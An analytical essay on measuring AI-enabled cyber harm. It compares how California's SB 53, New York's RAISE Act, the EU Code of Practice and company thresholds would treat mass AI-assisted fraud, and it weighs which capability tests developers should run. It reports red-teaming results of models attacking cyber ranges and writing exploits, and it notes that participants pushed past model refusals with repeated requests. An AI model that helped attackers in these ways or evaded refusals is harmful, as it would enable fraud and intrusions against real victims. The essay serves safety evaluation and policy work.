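A bad year counts for much more when severity is judged by the worst case than by the average. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 2% chance per year of an ordinary $200,000 claim. Those claims cost $40 million in an average year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a shared event in which 2,000 clients claim $200,000 each. That event would cost $400 million, but it adds only $4 million to the annual average.

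To survive the event, though, the insurer needs about $400 million in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $32 million a year. The clients therefore pay $36 million a year for an event that costs an average of $4 million a year. That is nearly as much as they pay for all the ordinary claims.

The event that Henderson and colleagues very roughly expect once every 206 years would cost the whole economy $100 billion to $250 billion. They call losses of that size catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with losses in other kinds of insurance. Insurers would pay only part of the cost, because policies exclude losses below a deductible and above a limit. Eling also thinks insurers could cover extreme cyber losses in principle, and he recommends capital requirements that reflect how clients' losses are connected.

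Governments should not simply copy the insurer's ninefold weight. A rich country can borrow $100 billion after an attack, so it does not need to keep that much in reserve. But the insurer's method could still be useful to regulators because it bases the extra weight on the cost of surviving a bad year, not on how frightening the scenario sounds.

### Harms without a price

Insurers' figures and GovAI's total both leave out important harms, most clearly deaths after attacks on hospitals. Eling describes how WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Delayed treatment can kill, but it is hard to show that an attack caused a particular death, because the patient was already ill.

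Ransomware gangs usually attack hospitals separately, so any deaths would be spread across many incidents. If 100 attacks a year each led to one death, a government that valued preventing a death at $10 million would count $1 billion of harm, even though no single attack looked like a catastrophe. Counting deaths therefore raises the estimated harm from ordinary criminal attacks. It could also raise the estimate for catastrophes, because a worm that disabled many hospitals at once would leave patients with nowhere else to go.

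In espionage, elite attackers do more of the harm, because the most valuable secrets are usually well protected and states have the most use for them. GovAI's total doesn't include most of this damage.

Counting military advantage gives elite attackers even more weight. A stolen weapons design or hidden access to a power grid may be worth nothing in peacetime and a great deal in a war, so its average value depends on how likely the war is. But the most capable states could already get both before AI, so AI could add little harm even if their operations do enormous harm in total.

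Everyday crime, too, does harm that hasn't been priced. Someone who has lost money to a fraudster may stop trusting messages from his bank, and if a million people did the same, online services would be less useful for everyone.

### What the laws count

Suppose a new AI model causes 100,000 extra frauds in a year and each victim loses $20,000, for a total of $2 billion. Whether this counts as severe depends heavily on a few words in each law.

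The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". At $20,000 each, more than 50,000 of the frauds would have to belong to the same incident to reach the dollar threshold. The act does not define "incident", so a court might treat one automated campaign as a single incident, but it almost certainly would not group together the crimes of thousands of unrelated people who used the same model.

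A second obstacle to counting the frauds is that SB 53 covers "theft by false pretense" only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who has the model write his messages and then deals with the victims himself is supervising it.

The oversight condition may also exclude the catastrophe that worries Halstead and Righetti most. If a hacker used AI to write an elite exploit, then built and released the worm himself, a person would have carried out the attack. SB 53 counts expert-level help to people only when it is for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even a worm that caused $100 billion in damage might fall outside the definition, unless a court decided that the model's own part was an unsupervised cyberattack.

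The results can be odd. A 5% yearly chance of an unsupervised AI attack that costs $1.1 billion would plausibly count as a catastrophic risk, though its expected loss is only $55 million a year. The frauds cost 36 times that expected loss but would probably not count as catastrophic.

An earlier draft was broader. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, the bill then covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It also covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included the hacker's worm. A gang's frauds could have counted as one scheme if the model had carried them out with limited human intervention. By the time of a later analysis by the same committee, the definition had been narrowed to a "single incident".

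New York's law changed in the same direction. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered "critical harm" of at least $1 billion, which did not have to come from a single incident. Except in cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention". If a person then inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. Under that version, $2 billion of fraud by an unsupervised model would probably have counted.

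The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) replaced the RAISE Act's original definition with one that matches California's, including the requirements of a single incident and a lack of human oversight. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, a state office must report every year on AI safety incidents and can recommend changes to the law, which may give lawmakers a reason to revisit the definition.

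### The European wording

The European Union's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its list of risks that every signatory must assess contains no damage threshold in euros and no mention of a single incident.

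One item on the list is "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The Code includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "attack scaling" under this heading. GovAI suggests that the wording could cover AI that helps criminals carry out many smaller attacks. This reading is reasonable for ransomware and other break-ins, but it fits the frauds less well, because a fraudster may never break into a computer and may not use sophisticated methods.

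Another item, harmful manipulation, fits many frauds better. It covers using deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations", especially in long exchanges where people don't realise what is happening. An AI that ran thousands of romance scams would match this description closely, while a fake invoice would match it less well. Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list, and the Code gives economic security as an example.

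A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The $2 billion might still not qualify if an older, free model could write the same messages, or if few of the victims lived in Europe.

The Code does not specify whether the average or the worst case matters more. It lists growth with the model's reach among the features that can make a risk systemic, which favours counting many small attacks. It also lists harm that is hard to reverse and harm that a few actors or events can trigger, which favour counting extremes. Signatories must estimate both probability and severity, but they can use either a probability distribution or words such as "moderate" and "critical".

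Developers also propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. For the risks on the list, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. So a developer could include the frauds in its assessment, conclude that $2 billion a year is acceptable, and release the model if it justified the decision to the EU's AI Office.

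### What the companies count

Halstead and Righetti report that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have committed to mitigating catastrophic cyber risks. They describe such safety policies as covering only especially severe or catastrophic risks. They cite documents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to show that companies handle lesser harms separately, for example by enforcing their rules for users. A developer might therefore ban the fraudsters' accounts without treating the frauds as a reason to delay or restrict the model.

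GovAI says that company frameworks typically focus on discrete events, such as individual cyberattacks. The American laws encourage this, because the frameworks they require need only cover catastrophic risks, which both states define in terms of a single incident. Companies are free to cover more than the laws require.

But GovAI also says that a 20% rise in cybercrime, or about $100 billion a year, would reach the damage thresholds that some companies use. This is true only if those companies add up separate incidents, because $100 billion spread over millions of thefts would not reach a threshold that applies to single events. The $2 billion of fraud would fall short either way, as it is only 2% as large.

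The table shows how the frauds would probably fare under each rule.

| Rule | People commit the frauds with the model's help | The model commits the frauds unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | No | Only if more than 50,000 frauds count as one incident |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Only if they involve cyberattacks and more than 50,000 belong to one scheme | If more than 50,000 belong to one scheme |
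| RAISE Act, original version | No | Probably |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly | Possibly |
| A company threshold of $100 billion a year | No | No |

A rule that adds up small losses also needs a time limit. At $2 billion a year, the frauds would reach $100 billion after 50 years, by which time nobody would be using the model. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers designing thresholds consider expected costs over about six to 12 months. They recommend using an average even though their own research concerns a rare catastrophe.

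One practical advantage of the single-incident rule is that people can usually tell when a $1 billion incident has happened, so a developer can report it, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. The 100,000 frauds would be much harder to notice. Complaints to the FBI rose by about 149,000 between 2024 and 2025, so even if every victim were American and complained, the extra frauds could be mistaken for an ordinary year's growth. GovAI likewise concludes that the data are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI. Regulators who want to count cumulative harm will therefore have to rely largely on estimates of how much a model helps attackers.

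## Which kinds of AI assistance should be tested?

Developers can test how much a model helps attackers, but they can't run every test before every release. A developer who expects most of the added harm to come from many small attacks should find out whether beginners can now break into systems, what a successful break-in costs, how many targets one person can handle, and how much AI helps with fraud and extortion. A developer who worries more about rare operations should find out whether the model can write exploits for well-defended, widely used software, complete long attacks on its own, and disrupt industrial equipment.

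Each test informs only some of the four factors in the harm formula:

| What to test | Matters most if harm comes from | Factors it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners' success with and without AI | Many small attacks | Attackers, chance of success |
| Cost of a successful break-in | Many small attacks | Attempts per attacker |
| Targets one person can handle | Many small attacks | Attempts per attacker |
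| Help with fraud and extortion | Many small attacks | Chance of success, damage per success |
| Exploits for well-defended software | Rare operations | Attackers, chance of success |
| Long attacks on test networks | Rare operations | Chance of success |
| Attacks on industrial systems | Rare operations | Chance of success |

### Beginners with and without AI

The most direct evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people to attempt three practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

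AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI. But the differences were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

The trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. If it had 40 novices in each group and 20% of those without AI finished the easiest attack, the margin of error on an 18-point rise would be about 20 points. Researchers would need nearly 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

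In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the trial had eight hours and the help of a chatbot, yet almost always failed the harder challenges. RAND published this retest four weeks after the trial's results, so the trial was quickly out of date.

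New trials should give beginners AI agents instead of chatbots, and record how many install an agent, choose a target and keep going. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, AI may add harm partly by keeping people from giving up, which raises the number of attackers.

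Competition results suggest that beginners may gain less from AI than experts do. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. But the organiser, Hack The Box, did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

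The term "uplift study" can describe a randomised trial or a much looser comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify the study's design or what the study estimates. A developer who cites an uplift study should state both.

### What a break-in costs

A cheap attempt is useful to a criminal only if it sometimes works:

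**Average cost per successful attack = cost per attempt / chance of success**

AISI measures both on practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each attempt, limited to a fixed amount of computing, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two and run them privately. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for only 11 steps before it stalled. DeepSeek did worse than an older Claude model, and its low price doesn't help an attacker if every attempt fails.

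Tests on real systems are a better check on these prices. In another experiment, a model found a five-step route that would let an ordinary user of a real system reach other users' data. AISI puts the cost of finding the route at under £150 and the total AI cost of the project at under £1,000.

None of these experiments measured how many targets one person can handle. To find out, researchers could give each volunteer an agent and 100 practice networks, then record how long the volunteer spends on each network. Someone who spends five minutes on each can attack 96 networks in an eight-hour day, but only eight if each takes an hour. The case of the hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites in September 2026 suggests that the time per target can be very short, but a single criminal case doesn't show what a typical user could do.

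AI assistance with fraud should be tested separately. The phishing and romance-scam experiments described earlier measured clicks and app installations, not payments. A more useful trial would continue until each volunteer agreed to send (fake) money or recognised the fraud. It would also record how much staff time each payment took, since staff time can limit a gang's income.

### Exploits for well-defended software

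Tests of exploit writing vary in how much of the work they leave to the model. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 severe flaws from ExploitBench. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

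FrontierCyber, a harder test, uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. The security company that runs it gives these success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any Elite challenge, which is somewhat reassuring. But Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are not very reliable, and some Elite challenges may be easier than predicted.

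Exploits of the flaws Astra found still don't seem to meet GovAI's definition of an elite exploit. One took control of a widely used database program, but only with that program's privileges, which are usually lower than an administrator's. Another worked against a common browser after Irregular switched off the sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer.

Planted flaws can make models look more capable than they are. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, all the models the contractor Booz Allen tested scored near the maximum on a planted flaw. On a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, all nine leading models scored zero. This was only one flaw, and Astra has since shown that a model can find others. Still, a developer who tested models only on the planted flaw would have learned almost nothing about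 their ability to exploit real software.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", reflects the rare-operations view. A model meets it if it can write working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Neither condition covers cost, fraud or the number of people who could use the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical", although Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", so a release rule should specify which software and defences count as hardened.

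GovAI's Elite Exploit Uplift threshold is more specific, and a study of it could be fairly small. If a quarter of professional hackers could write elite exploits after three months with the model, there would be only about a 4% chance that 11 randomly chosen hackers would all fail, so 11 failures would be good evidence that the model is below the threshold. The study would still take almost three person-years of skilled work. Any successful exploits would be dangerous, so the researchers would have to keep them secret until the software's makers had fixed the flaws.

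### Long attacks and industrial systems

Tests built on single challenges leave out much of the work in a major operation. AISI explains that real attacks require dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts weeks. Its cyber ranges test whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps.

In the spring of 2026, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed Cooling Tower before. But both tests start with the attacker already inside the network, and neither has anyone defending it, so these results are weak evidence that a model could black out a defended power grid.

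AISI then made the test harder. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of the first tests. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the details:

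| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded 12 times out of 12, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. However, the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a criminal.

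Failures matter more in tests of rare operations, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each run has a 3% chance of working, 100 independent runs have about a 95% chance of at least one success and would cost $16,800 at $168 each. A tester would need about 99 failures in a row to rule out a 3% success rate with 95% confidence, but most published range tests use about ten runs.

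The computing budget matters for the same reason. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step industrial attack. Each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same improvement, with no sign of levelling off. A developer worried about ordinary criminals can test with a budget of about $100, but the results would reveal little about what a state could do if it spent millions on one target.

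Active defenders are the most important thing missing from the tests. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra did much better almost everywhere else. An attacker who breaks into 1,000 small firms can succeed even if many of them notice, but a team that needs months inside a power company has to stay undetected. A range with active defenders would therefore be especially useful for judging rare operations. Sperisen and colleagues also recommend such tests but warn that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

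### When one test serves both views

A model that can carry out a whole attack cheaply is a concern under either view. Criminals could use it to attack more firms, and a more capable group could use it for much of the work in a destructive operation. The September hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, which would pay for about 30 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A single range test can help assess both risks if the tester records each run's cost and duration as well as whether it succeeded.

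The tester should also run the test with the model's safeguards on and off. Ordinary criminals mostly have to use the public version, so the result with safeguards on better shows how much they gain. In one OpenAI evaluation that Fortune describes, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the RAND trial, refusals slowed participants down but did not always stop them. Half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests.

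Sophisticated attackers may get around safeguards, so results from testing AI without them are more informative about rare operations. These results also give an early warning of what everyone may be able to do later. AISI found that leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and that the downloadable models' safeguards barely hindered its tests. If that gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a downloadable model could match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps may not predict how quickly downloadable models will catch up with the latest jumps in ability.

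### Where the tests come apart

A model can be very good at helping with fraud but no help with exploits. AI-written phishing emails were already as effective as those of human experts in 2024, but AISI says no model could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A developer who tested only hacking at that time would have missed a real increase in criminals' abilities, while phishing tests alone would have given no warning that Mythos Preview would later solve 73% of the expert tasks.

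Finding flaws and exploiting them are also separate skills. Anthropic ran five cyber tests on Claude Opus 5, none of which measures fraud. It found that the model had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially worse than Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. An outside review, Ho's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

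Anthropic sets different safeguards for the two skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, any user of Fable can search source code for flaws, but filters block other risky cyber requests. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to it. This approach makes sense if exploits are the main danger, because defenders can still use Fable to find flaws in their own code. The filters would do much less to stop fraud, because a message that tricks someone into paying a false invoice need not mention hacking.

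### The factors these tests leave out

None of the tests above measures how many people would choose to attack, how often fear of arrest would stop them, or how much damage each success would cause. RAND's trial counts people who can complete an attack, and most of them would never commit a crime. A cyber range records whether the model reached its goal, but there are no real financial losses to measure.

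Experts also know least about these factors. Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of AI's effect on the numbers of attackers and attempts, and on the damage, varied much more than their estimates of its effect on the chance of success. Another hacking benchmark would mostly improve the estimate for the chance of success, which is already the least uncertain.

Developers could learn more about the number of attackers from their own records of misuse. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security researchers build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. The database would not cover criminals who run downloaded models privately, but researchers could use it to check whether people banned by a developer go on to commit crimes, which they cannot learn from laboratory tests.

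### Choosing one more study

Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone or only to vetted users. A general release would bring $2 billion a year in extra benefits, and a vetted release would add no harm. The developer can run only one test before it decides, either a fraud trial or an exploit test. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the model greatly helps fraudsters and, independently, a 10% chance that it can write elite exploits. If the model has neither ability, it adds no harm.

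The two views disagree about how much harm each ability would cause. All the figures are invented:

| | Many small attacks | Rare operations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm if the model greatly helps fraudsters | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly harm if it can write elite exploits | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly harm from general release | $2.51 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Best decision without a study | Vetted release | General release |
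| Value of the fraud trial | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Value of the exploit test | Nothing | $0.8 billion |

Under the small-attacks view, the expected harm exceeds the $2 billion benefit, so the developer would restrict the model. A fraud trial has a 50% chance of showing that the model gives little help. In that case, the developer would release it to everyone and gain almost $2 billion, so the trial is worth about $1 billion on average. The exploit test is worth nothing because the developer would restrict the model whatever the result.

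Under the rare-operations view, the developer would release the model to everyone unless the exploit test found the dangerous ability. Restricting the model in that case would save $8.25 billion, and the chance of that case is 10%, so the test is worth about $0.8 billion. If the test detected only half of the dangerous models, it would be worth half as much. The fraud trial can't change the decision, because even a bad result would raise the expected harm only to $1.5 billion, too little to justify restricting the model.

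A developer who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should run the fraud trial, because it is worth about $0.63 billion and the exploit test is worth $0.44 billion. If the chance that the model can write elite exploits were 20% instead of 10%, the two studies would be worth about the same. At 30%, the exploit test would be worth more.

The choice of test should also depend on earlier results. If the developer were already 95% sure that the model greatly helps fraudsters, the fraud trial would be worth only $0.1 billion under the small-attacks view. Repeating RAND's original challenges with a stronger agent would also add little information, since an older agent has already solved them all.

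The study also has to finish before the model is replaced. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks later. A three-month study of professional hackers would still have been running when the new model arrived. If the hackers succeeded, the result would probably also apply to the next model, but if they failed, the developer would have to test again.
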